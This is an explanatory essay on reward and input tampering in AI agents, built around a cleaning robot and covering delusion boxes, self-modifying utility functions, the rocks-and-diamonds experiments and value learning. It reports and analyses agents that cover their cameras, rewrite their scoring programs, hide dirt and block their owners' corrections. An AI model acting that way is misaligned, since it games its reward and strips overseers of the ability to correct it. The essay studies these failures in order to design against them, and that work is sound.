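Each candidate model q is a program that may include random steps. P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h in response to the agent's actions. For example, a model that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 otherwise gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The prior ρ(q) favours short programs, and argmax selects the model with the largest product of P(h | q) and ρ(q). This agent keeps only that one model, whereas the agents in the earlier sections average over many possible worlds.

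That model usually leaves some doubt about the hidden states of the world. Let z be one possible sequence of hidden states. The agent calculates the utility of each sequence and averages over them:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, λ(h)) · u_λ(h, z)

If the robot's model has a hidden variable for whether the floor is clean, with utility 1 for clean and 0 for dirty, then u(h) is the probability that the floor is clean.

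This utility is still a function of the history, because the history determines both the model and the probabilities, so two worlds that produce the same history have the same utility. But a camera frame now counts only as evidence about the floor, and how strong that evidence is depends on what the robot has done. Suppose the robot thinks the floor is equally likely to be clean or dirty. Through a clear lens, a frame showing a clean floor has a 99 per cent chance of appearing if the floor is clean and a 1 per cent chance if it is dirty, so seeing one raises the robot's estimate of the probability that the floor is clean to 99 per cent. If the robot has just put a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens, the same frame is certain to appear either way, and the estimate stays at 50 per cent. The earlier proof that forging is at least as good as honest work does not apply, because it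 assumed that utility depends only on observations.

The agent needs a reasonable model before it can use this utility function. Hibbard therefore gives it a separate training utility, which makes it explore and learn until a set time. In his 2015 book, he suggests using the knowledge-seeking agent's utility for this. No known algorithm finds the best model among all programs, so a practical agent would have to search a limited set or accept an approximation.

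### An example with three hidden variables

Hibbard's first example is a small world with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. The agent has two observations, o and p.

| Variable | Value at each step |
|---|---|
| s | With probability 0.99, true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true; otherwise the opposite |
| r | The previous value of s |
| v | The previous value of r |
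| o | The current s, unless the agent overwrites it |
| p | The current v, unless the agent overwrites it |

The agent controls four switches. Switches b, c and d together act as a delusion box. When b turns overwriting on, c and d set what o and p show. Switch a is the agent's guess. The designer, who has not seen the agent's model, defines utility as 1 when a equals "the environment variable that is not observed" in o or p, and 0 otherwise. None of the switches affects s, r or v.

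During training, the agent learns that hidden variables affect its observations. As long as s does not take the opposite value, o and p usually repeat a cycle of seven pairs of values. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so o and p cannot generate that cycle alone. When the agent overwrites o and p for a few steps and then stops, the cycle also usually resumes at the point it would have reached without the interference. The agent's model therefore needs at least three hidden variables to track the position in the cycle. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidate sets of rules of the simplest possible kind, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He argues that an agent with enough training will very probably learn the true model, though an unlucky run of coincidences could mislead it. The designer's description then matches r, the only hidden variable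 that neither observation shows.

### Why the agent leaves its observations alone

After training, the utility of a history is the probability that the guess is right:

u(h) = P(r is true | h) if a is true, and P(r is false | h) if a is false

An agent that knows nothing about r gets 0.5 whatever it guesses. To do better, it needs evidence about r, which comes from o and p. Overwriting them leaves r unchanged and removes the evidence. The agent's model predicts this, so every plan that includes overwriting has a lower expected utility than the same plan without it.

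According to Hibbard's book, the agent estimates r correctly 99 per cent of the time if it leaves its observations alone and 50 per cent of the time if it overwrites them. The rules of the example imply somewhat different figures. Since r is always the previous value of s, and o showed that value, an agent that leaves its observations alone is always right. If it overwrites them, its accuracy falls gradually, as s takes the opposite value on occasions the agent cannot see.

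| Steps in a row with overwritten observations | Chance that the next guess is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 99% |
| 7 | 96% |
| 70 | 72% |
| 350 | 51% |

A single blind step therefore lowers the agent's expected utility by only 0.01. The agent still prefers not to forge an observation, because forging brings no gain to offset that loss.

In the second example, the agent has to predict the next value of a hidden variable s, which it can observe only through o. This variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent can again overwrite o. If it watches o instead, it is certain of three values in every four and has an even chance of guessing the other, so its average utility is 0.875. If it always overwrites o, the average falls to 0.5.

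If the designer had defined utility over the observation, rewarding the agent for matching o instead of s, the agent could make any guess and then set o to agree with it.

| What the guess has to match | Watch | Overwrite o with the guess |
|---|---|---|
| The observation o | 0.875 | 1 |
| The hidden variable s | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The world and the delusion box are the same in both rows, so the choice of variable alone reverses the agent's preference.

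### The covered lens

The same change also fixes the cleaning robot's original fault. Suppose ordinary cleaning keeps the floor clean four-fifths of the time, and sweeping blind keeps it clean two-fifths of the time. If we ignore the short time before an unswept floor gets dirty, the values at γ = 0.99 are as follows.

| Policy | Utility from the camera's score | Utility from the estimated floor |
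|---|---|---|
| Clean normally | 80 | 80 |
| Cover the lens and sweep blind | 100 | 40 |
| Cover the lens and stop | 100 | 0 |

The robot now has no reason to cover its lens, and it has a reason to clear the lens if something else covers it.

The repair requires a model in which covering the lens hides the floor without cleaning it. The robot could learn this by covering the lens during training, uncovering it later and finding the floor dirty. If it never uncovered the lens, a model in which the photograph cleans the floor would fit its camera frames equally well. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a similar point with an agent that collects diamonds and can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The agent can later remove the pictures and see where the diamonds really are, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps its model predict future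 observations.

### How general is the argument?

Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates his proposal by two examples and does not prove it for any broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, supply a more general result for an agent that takes a single action. They divide the state of the world into an inner state š, such as the position on a chess board, and a delusion d, which describes what has happened to the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action a is

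V(a) = Σ_š B(š | a) · u(š)

where B gives the agent's beliefs about the result of the action. The delusion has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by deceiving itself. Everitt and Hutter report that Hibbard considers his own utility functions different in spirit from theirs, although they think a similar argument covers both.

With only one action, the agent has no later decisions that better observations could improve. The theorem therefore shows that the agent has no motive to forge observations, but not that it has a motive to make honest ones. Hibbard says agents do have this motive, because they must refine their estimates to maximise utility. But his examples give the agent utility for correct guesses, which makes accurate knowledge valuable in itself.

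The cleaning robot gains from looking at the floor only if what it sees could change what it does, for instance by showing it where the dirt is. If it believes that the floor has an 80 per cent chance of being clean, its utility is 0.8. Looking would raise this to 1 with probability 0.8 and lower it to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.8. A robot that sweeps the whole room on a fixed route whatever it sees therefore gains nothing from its camera.

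Hibbard notes a related exception for deterministic worlds. If s in his first example always followed its rule, an agent that had learned the model could predict r forever without further observations. Forging its observations would then neither help nor harm it, so it would switch off its sensors for any small saving, and would never find out if its model were wrong.

He replied in 2015 that the universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly. This makes strict indifference unlikely, but the incentive to observe may still be weak. If s deviated from its rule once in a million steps, the agent would lose one millionth of a unit of utility by not observing for a step.

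### Finding the floor in the model

A designer who writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model cannot refer to the model's variables by name. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, which might include text, images or sounds, and having a procedure search the learned model for something that matches it. One of his examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to identify both the person and his health. Hibbard assumes suitable matching procedures exist but does not describe them.

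He says the approach can work in chess, where the designer knows the whole environment and can program the model directly. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. The physical world lies between these cases, because people know enough about it to describe what they want but cannot program a complete model of it.

A specification may match nothing in the agent's model, in which case the agent fails or continues learning, which may produce a match. It may also match several things. In the first example, "the environment variable that is not observed" identifies r because the model contains exactly one such variable, and a second hidden variable would make the description ambiguous.

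A wrong match is more dangerous, because the agent will act on it. The robot's model might contain one variable for the floor and another for the picture of the floor that reaches the image sensor. A specification based on photographs of clean floors could match the picture variable, and the robot would then have as much reason to cover its lens as before. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function of this kind. It depends on the state of the world, but only through the reward as altered by the agent's delusion, so the agent gets the maximum by setting that reward to 1. Defining utility over a model therefore helps only if the utility function refers to the right part of the model.

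The match must also hold as the agent keeps learning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a model that represents 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1). Another model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models, a utility function that uses these numbers directly would favour the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its current model, which would stop it from learning. The paper describes a design that avoids this incentive by having the agent plan as though its current model will stay in use. Even then, the utility function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may be able to exploit the errors.

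The same paper points out that a belief cannot contain more information than the history it summarises. Any task that a designer can specify through the agent's beliefs could therefore, in principle, be specified as a function of its history. The practical advantage of using beliefs is that a designer who cannot list every way of tampering may still be able to describe a clean floor and have the robot use its model to work out which actions lead to one.

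### Planning with an imperfect model

Hibbard's agent learns the true model in both examples. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty and colleagues published in May 2026, considers what can happen when the model is wrong. Let T be the true transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and T′ the agent's approximation. The two are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

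J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

where J_T and J_T′ are the expected discounted rewards under the two models. The definition has the same form as hackability, with two models of the world in place of two reward functions.

The main theorem implies that the result Skalse and colleagues proved for rewards also holds for transition models. If the set of policies contains an open set, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

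The proof is again to look for a small change to a policy that raises one value and lowers the other. If the open set contains no such change, the two values must increase in the same direction throughout it. Because each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends from the open set to all policies, so the two models rank every policy in the same order.

The theorem does not apply directly to Hibbard's agent, because it assumes a finite world whose current state the agent can see. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave hidden states to future work. The theorem also counts any reversal, however small, and does not show that the agent's best plan changes. In Hibbard's first example, an agent that learned a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.99 would have an imperfect model, but it would still do best by watching s and copying it.

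In another respect, Hibbard's agent is more exposed to model errors than the theorem assumes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues keep the reward function correct and vary only the predictions, while Hibbard's agent uses its model both to predict the future and to calculate utility. Hibbard accepts that errors in the model will cause errors in the utility function, but argues that they can also cause failures less subtle than wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

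Bhamidipaty and colleagues also calculate how accurate a model must be to rule out large reversals. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions for any state and action, measured as the greatest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, no two policies can differ by more than ε in opposite directions under the two models as long as 1/(1 − γ) is at most

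H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For the robot, γ is 0.99 and the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ), is 100. Ruling out reversals of more than a tenth of that maximum requires an error δ of at most about 0.11 per cent. The same standard allows an error of 1.2 per cent at γ = 0.9, but only 0.011 per cent at γ = 0.999. A patient agent therefore needs a much more accurate model than a short-sighted one, because small errors add up over a long plan.

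### Dirt under the rug

The robot can still fail even if it never interferes with its camera. Suppose the room has a rug that nobody lifts during training. A model in which dirt disappears when the robot pushes it under the rug predicts every camera frame as well as the true model does. It is also likely to be shorter, since it does not track hidden dirt. Hibbard's first step would then select the wrong model because it is simpler.

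The robot can push dirt under the rug faster than it can carry it to the bin, so it has time to make the visible floor cleaner. Suppose, as with the earlier scoring rule for the visible floor, that pushing dirt under the rug earns 0.9 per step by the robot's estimate and 0.5 by the designer's.

| Policy | Value in the robot's model | Intended value |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the dirt to the bin | 80 | 80 |
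| Push the dirt under the rug | 90 | 50 |

The robot uses the rug. The two columns rank the policies in opposite orders, as in the definition of exploitability. The accuracy guarantee doesn't help here, because δ is the largest error anywhere in the model. The model assigns probability 1 to the dirt disappearing, which never happens, so δ is 1 however well the model predicts everything else.

Research on learned models suggests where to look for such errors. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) study models that generate realistic video of an action's consequences but drift from what would really happen. They hypothesise that these errors concentrate in situations that the training data rarely covers. They conclude that the problem is one of data coverage, and they use predictions of where a model will fail to decide what further data to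 collect.

That approach could help the robot if its training included some frames of the floor under a rug. Lifting the rug a few times would produce frames that contradict the shorter model, and the robot would have to adopt one that tracks the dirt. But if no frame ever shows what is under the rug, the wrong model predicts every frame correctly, so searching for prediction errors would not reveal the problem.

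## Would the agent change its own reward function or utility function?

A robot that covers the lens or pushes dirt under a rug leaves its goal as the designer wrote it. A capable robot might also be able to change the goal. Suppose the scoring program runs on the robot's own computer, and the robot finds a command that replaces the program with one that returns 1 for every image. Suppose also, for now, that the robot can't reach the lens, so the most it can earn without the command is 0.8 per step, by cleaning.

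After the rewrite, every action scores 1, so the robot has no reason to clean, and we assume that it stops. The new program would score a future without cleaning at 100, while the old program would score it at 0, because the camera would show a dirty floor at every step. The old program would score a future of cleaning at 80. Whether the robot makes the rewrite depends on which program it uses to evaluate the future. Under current-utility evaluation, it uses the program it has before the rewrite.

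### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three agents that evaluate changes to their own utility function differently. In the paper's model, each action consists of an ordinary action a and a choice of the utility function u′ that the agent will have from the next step. If u′ is the same as the current function u, nothing changes. Otherwise the agent's policy also changes, from π to a policy π′ that is optimal for u′. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a single fixed policy can prescribe different actions as the history grows.

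The agents assign these values to choosing a and u′ after history h:

Hedonistic: E[u′(hao) + γ · V(π, hao)]

Ignorant: E[u(hao) + γ · V(π, hao)]

Realistic: E[u(hao) + γ · V(π′, hao)]

E is the average over the next observation o, and V(π, hao) is the value of following π from then on. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent scores every step with its present function, but expects to keep acting as it does now even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts how it will act after the modification.

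| Agent | Function that scores the future | Value of cleaning | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later one | 80 | 100 |
| Ignorant | The present one | 80 | 80 |
| Realistic | The present one | 80 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function, because adopting one that always equals 1 gives it the maximum value. In an example from the paper, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards that depend on legal moves and on who wins. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and uses the command to set its utility function to 1. Afterwards it only needs to stop anyone from changing the function back. Everitt and colleagues consider this the worst case, since an agent that cares only about survival could be hard to stop, but they note that such an agent might also not care whether it is shut down.

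The ignorant agent is indifferent to the rewrite, which it values at 80 because it expects to continue cleaning. It may therefore make harmful changes to itself by accident. A Mars rover with this defect might drive into a rock and damage its own computer. Designers tend to produce ignorant agents when they treat the agent as separate from the world its actions affect, as in AIXI.

The realistic agent makes only harmless changes. If its initial policy is optimal, then after every history it actually reaches, its current policy chooses an action as good, by the original function, as the initial policy's choice. To see why, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the worse action lowers the new policy's expected value, and keeping the original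 policy is strictly better.

Some harmless changes are useful, such as a rewrite that speeds up the agent's calculations. A designer therefore doesn't have to penalise self-modification in the utility function, and such a penalty would be hard to write without also ruling out improvements.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that the realistic agent does well according to its original function, since it maximises that function. The result depends on the agent knowing what each modification will do. A real robot would have to learn what the command does, and might run it before finding out. The result also assumes that modifications affect neither the utility of a history nor the agent's predictions about the world. The model lets the agent make any modification at any time, so the result also covers agents with fewer opportunities.

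### Hibbard's earlier proof

Hibbard had proved a similar result in 2012. In his version, a policy takes a history and returns both an action and the policy to use next. The value of a policy π is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π returns after h. The agent's own policy, π*, always returns the pair with the highest value.

Suppose that after some history π* returned a different policy, π′. Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so π′ must be worth more than π* after the chosen action. This value is an average over the next observation, so π′ must be worth more than π* after at least one possible observation. The immediate utility and the discount are the same for both policies at that point, so π′ must return a better pair than π* does. But π* returns the best pair by definition, so it never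 switches to a different policy.

The proof also assumes that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the discount is geometric with a constant γ. An agent with other discount weights may have good reason to rewrite itself. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the short-sighted agent that keeps postponing its reward would better satisfy its present preferences if it could force its next self to collect the reward.

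Hibbard assumes that the agent modifies itself only when doing so is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption makes his statement true even of ignorant agents, which are indifferent to changes and so would make none. Their own theorem lets the agent break ties in any way, so it covers every optimal policy, whereas Hibbard's shows only that an optimal policy without self-modification exists.

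An agent can keep its utility function and still improve its beliefs. Hibbard explains that an agent cannot use its existing predictions to judge whether a different way of predicting would be more accurate. Instead, it compares models of the world by how well they explain its past history, and its definition already includes this comparison.

### Paths from an action to a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses causal influence diagrams to find out what an agent has reason to influence. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards, and circles everything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

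An agent can gain by influencing a variable only if the diagram has a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through that variable, to a reward. If every path from the variable to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain only by making the variable more informative. An arrow shows only that an effect is possible, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists.

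If the cleaning robot can reach both the lens and the scoring program, its diagram contains these paths:

action → floor → image → reward

action → lens → image → reward

action → scoring program → reward

The designer wants the robot to earn reward by changing the state of the floor. The robot could instead tamper with its input by altering the lens, or with its reward function by altering the scoring program.

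The paper defines both kinds of tampering by reference to the designer's intentions. A designer assumes that, under certain conditions, the scoring program will at least eventually match the intended reward. For example, the robot must not edit the program, and the owner's corrections must reach it. The robot tampers with the reward function if it influences the program by breaking one of these conditions. Forging an update from the manufacturer therefore counts as tampering, and so does avoiding a correction, even though that leaves the program unchanged.

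The robot tampers with its input if it changes how the camera image relates to the floor by more than the designer intended. It is allowed to turn its head, which changes what the camera sees, but not to put a photograph in front of the camera. A self-driving car would tamper with its input if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

### Rocks and diamonds

The same paper tests its designs on a small grid game. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and at each step its reward is

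(diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area)

Each weight is either 1 or −1, and stepping on a special tile switches it. The user wants diamonds, but the weights initially reward rocks instead. If the agent passes the user's tile, the user corrects both weights. The paper works out how an optimal agent of each design would behave.

| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does |
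|---|---|---|
| Standard | The reward it will receive | Sets both weights to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, foreseeing changes | The score under the present weights, allowing for how new weights would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and the special tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | The score under the present weights, as if they would never change | Neither avoids the user nor uses the special tiles, and collects diamonds |
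| Direct learning | The intended reward, inferred from the user's feedback | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Works out that this function would reward diamonds, and collects them |

The two designs that use the current function evaluate every future state with the weights in force when the agent chooses its action. This removes the arrow from later weights to reward, so the agent gains nothing by making the weights more generous. But another path remains:

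action → later weights → later actions → rocks and diamonds → reward

An agent that foresees changes to its weights can therefore gain by keeping them as they are, so that its later actions serve its present goal. It is equivalent to the realistic agent. In this game it protects the wrong goal, and its avoidance of the user counts as tampering with the reward function, as just defined.

An agent that ignores changes to its reward weights plans as though its present weights would control all its later actions. This removes the arrow from later weights to later actions in the causal diagram, so the agent has no reason to influence the weights. It starts out wanting rocks, makes no special effort to avoid the user, and uses the corrected weights once the user has changed them.

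These conclusions require the reward function to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the cleaning robot's owner inspected its program and unlocked more rooms when she liked what she saw, the robot could gain by changing the program to please her. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on later reward functions. For the agent that foresees changes, the reward function must carry no information about what will happen next, because otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

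In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment with trained agents in an earlier version of the game. In that version, the agent could change the reward by pushing words around the grid, which held more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. It earned more reward than an agent that used the current reward function, but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

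The current-function agent in this experiment learned two separate values, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and maximised whichever the words currently described. It had to be told how the words determined the reward, which an ordinary learning agent does not know. Removing the incentive to tamper does not prevent tampering as a side effect, because the agent could still push the reward word by accident and would then start collecting rocks.

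### Would it resist correction?

An agent that protects its present goal also protects it against changes by its owner. Under the earlier rule B, which scores only how clean the visible floor is, the robot earns 90 if it skips the floor under the sofa and 80 if it cleans the whole floor. The owner values these policies at 50 and 80 respectively, so she wants to install a better rule. A realistic robot predicts that it would then clean the whole floor, which is worth 80 under its present rule. At γ = 0.99, it would give up as many as 11 steps of reward to block the correction permanently, even though the correction is worth 30 to the owner.

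Everitt and colleagues accept this objection and note that it applies to more than corrections by the owner. If a designer intends the utility function to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent will have an incentive to stop the learning. If the designer adds random exploration that lowers expected utility, the agent may have an incentive to remove the exploration, and may then never discover that its model of the world is wrong.

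*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this with a design that ignores changes to the reward function. A robot built this way values its future at 90 whether or not the owner installs the new rule, so it has no reason to resist. It also has no reason to protect the rule from accidents, and this same indifference makes the ignorant agent dangerous to itself. According to the paper, the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

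The choice may also depend on the learning algorithm. The paper cites analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

Another reply is to let the agent plan for corrections without being able to steer them. In direct learning, the agent's goal is the intended reward, which no action can change, and the user's feedback is only evidence about it. The agent therefore wants the feedback to be informative rather than favourable, but it might still forcefully interrogate the user to get information. The designer must also specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so cannot learn the relationship from data. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

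In the counterfactual design, the agent uses the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed policy, chosen for its safety, had been in charge. The agent can learn what this function is from how users normally update it, so the designer does not have to specify what users' feedback means. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if the safe policy is to stand still, the owner would never have seen the robot skip the sofa and might never have corrected the rule.

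The paper therefore suggests combining the approaches, so that the agent learns about its goal but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the present reward function, and the agent has no reason to prevent this. This argument about incentives is convincing, but the approach still relies on the user to notice the problem and on the agent not to damage the means of correction by accident.

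### Protecting the input as well

The robot could still cover its lens, because its present program gives a black image a score of 1. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues note that the realistic agent in their chess example would not change its utility function, but that the theorem doesn't rule out the agent changing the chessboard program to report a win.

| Policy | Value from the present program, applied to images | Value from the present program, applied to the estimated floor |
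|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 80 |
| Rewrite the program and stop cleaning | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the lens and stop cleaning | 100 | 0 |

The right-hand column adds Hibbard's proposal to base utility on the agent's model of the world. The 2021 paper calls this a belief-based reward and recommends it as a defence against input tampering. The approach requires observations that sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task, as well as a correct reading of the agent's beliefs.

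The paper also considers rewards based on the full history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In one version of the game, the policy is to move one step up, move one step right, and then stop. This works in principle but has little practical use, because a designer who knows the right policy can program it directly.

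The agent's incentive to tamper also depends on whether it shares a camera with the reward function. A robot that covers a shared camera loses information it may need. The incentive is stronger if the owner scores the floor with a separate camera on the ceiling, because the robot can cover that one and still see where it is going.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, an agent that combines a belief-based reward with the design that ignores changes cannot gain by either kind of tampering. This holds however capable the agent becomes, whereas a clever enough agent might defeat locks and encryption. But the guarantee covers only the agent's incentives to tamper, so the reward may still be misspecified and the agent may still do harm as a side effect. The paper also leaves turning the designs into practical algorithms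 to later work.

### A test with learning agents

In June 2026, Evgenii Opryshko and colleagues tested a practical form of current-utility evaluation in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their agent treats each new experience (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) as a possible modification of itself, because learning from it may change what the agent values. The agent decides whether to accept each experience before adding it to its training data.

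To decide, the agent makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, typically 5,000 in the gridworlds. One copy learns from the new experience and the other does not. The agent then simulates both resulting policies and scores them with its present estimates:

score = Σₖ γᵏ · R̂(sₖ, aₖ) + γⁿ · Q̂(sₙ, aₙ)

The sum runs over the first n steps, k = 0 to n − 1. R̂ is a learned model of the reward, and Q̂ is the agent's estimate of the value of everything after those steps. The agent accepts the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode. To save time, it runs the comparison only when the reward differs noticeably from what R̂ predicted.

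Training the copies for many steps is essential, because a version that compared the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only once the agent has begun to value the new behaviour, and by then its reward model also scores that behaviour highly. With the longer forecast, the agent can see where an experience would lead while it still has its old values.

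The paper proves that, under this rule, if each policy's score is within ε of its true intended value, the agent rejects any experience that would lower the intended value by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The threshold is 2ε because the agent compares two scores, each of which can be off by ε. For the cleaning robot, learning to cover the lens would reduce the intended value from 80 to 0, so the robot would reject that experience if its scores were off by less than 40.

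The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, so it does not exclude a gradual decline over many accepted experiences. It is also only as good as the estimates. If ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors in R̂ and Q̂ for any state and action, then with exact simulations

ε ≤ ε_R · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ · ε_Q

With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, the main settings for the gridworlds, this allows ε to be as large as 15.7 times the reward error plus 0.21 times the other error. One badly misjudged state can therefore make the guarantee too weak to be useful, although the two scores share many errors, which should partly cancel.

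Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, with ten runs of each. They added a source of false reward to every control task. In one, a robotic arm could earn 50 points by staying in a small region for 15 steps, as though holding down a button. Ordinary learners exploited the false rewards, while agents with the accept-or-reject rule performed about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the intended reward.

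The method needs some initial data without hacking, since the agent has to form its present values before it can use them to judge anything. In the gridworlds, this data came from versions of the games that made the hack impossible. In the control tasks, it came from random actions, which were unlikely to trigger the false reward. In one gridworld, 300 steps of initial training were enough for all ten runs, but with no initial training the agent did no better than an ordinary learner.

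Much of the benefit may come from this initial data rather than the rule. Agents that accepted every experience but kept the reward model learned from the initial data matched the agents trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. Keeping the reward model fixed is itself a simple form of current-utility evaluation. The rule made the clearest difference in Absent Supervisor, where the fixed reward model was inaccurate and performance collapsed without the rule.

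The method alone did not solve input tampering. In Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, it worked only when the researchers gave the agent a simulator that tracked the tomatoes' real state. It would also fail in a game like CoastRunners if the reward model had already learned to value the targets, because circling to collect them would then score highly under that model. The extra calculations made training in the control tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

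The 2026 version of rocks and diamonds also differs from the 2021 version in its initial reward, which matters for the objection about correction. In the 2026 version, the reward is right at first, with 1 point per step for a diamond and −1 for a rock, and a switch changes the reward for rocks to 10. The agent passes by keeping the values it learned initially. In the 2021 game, the initial reward was wrong, so an agent that kept its first values would have failed.

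## Can an agent learn what is wanted from a reward it can corrupt?

An agent that judges every change by its initial values depends on those values being right. In value learning, the agent instead treats the right utility function as unknown and infers it from evidence such as rewards, instructions or people's behaviour. But the agent may be able to corrupt that evidence, as a robot can by covering its camera lens.

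### Averaging over possible goals

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. People have other goals, so a very capable reward agent will often work against them. His alternative, the value learner, has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability in the light of the history. After history h, it values action a at

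V(ha) = Σ P(h′ | ha) · Σᵤ P(u | h′) · u(h′)

where the outer sum runs over complete future histories h′. For each possible future, the agent works out how probable each utility function would be if that future happened, and uses those probabilities to average the utilities. A robot that doesn't know which room its owner wants cleaned can therefore gain by asking her, because it judges each future by the goal that her answer would support.

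*Value learners and wireheading*, an online post, argues that Dewey's formula does not permit wireheading in the usual sense. The agent's utility comes from a rule about evidence, so overwriting a stored number achieves nothing unless the rule counts that number as evidence. Dewey lets the designer choose this rule and the candidate functions. If the rule treats the camera's score as the owner's opinion, a score of 1 from a covered lens becomes evidence that she wants the lens covered.

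Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies a related danger, that an agent may steer its own learning towards values that are easier to satisfy. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner prefers quiet to a clean floor, and knows that she always says "leave it" when she is on the phone. If it treats her latest reply as final, and standing still is the easier goal, it will ask her whether to clean while she is on the phone. Armstrong works out when the problem arises for some types of agent and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

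He also proposes a principle that rules out this kind of steering, called the conservation of expected ethics. The agent's present probability for each utility function must equal its average later probability, taken over what it might observe. So a reply that the robot can predict with certainty should leave the probability at 10 per cent.

### Two beliefs about reward

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* turns a version of this principle into a constraint on actions. In value reinforcement learning, the evidence about the true utility function is an ordinary reward signal. The agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s, and receives one reward r. It has two sets of beliefs:

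- B predicts what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that a leads to s, and B(r | s) is the probability of receiving r in s, allowing for anything that has happened to the sensors.
- C concerns the goal. C(u) is the prior probability that u is the true utility function. C(r | s) is the total probability of the functions that give s a utility of r, so it predicts the reward that an honest signal would deliver.

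After receiving r, the agent discards every function that disagrees with it and rescales the rest:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s)

The square bracket equals 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. The value of an action is the expected utility under the beliefs the agent will have afterwards:

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) · Σᵣ B(r | s) · Σᵤ C(u | s, r) · u(s)

Without a further constraint, this agent is equivalent to a reward agent, even though it appears to care about the state of the world. Every function that still has positive probability after the update has u(s) = r, so the innermost sum equals r. The value is then Σₛ B(s | a) · Σᵣ B(r | s) · r, which is the expected received reward. The two beliefs are inconsistent when combined, because B's prediction of a reward of 1 allows for the covered lens, but the update treats that 1 as the state's true utility.

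### A constraint that removes the incentive

Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions for which the two beliefs agree. An action is consistency-preserving if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

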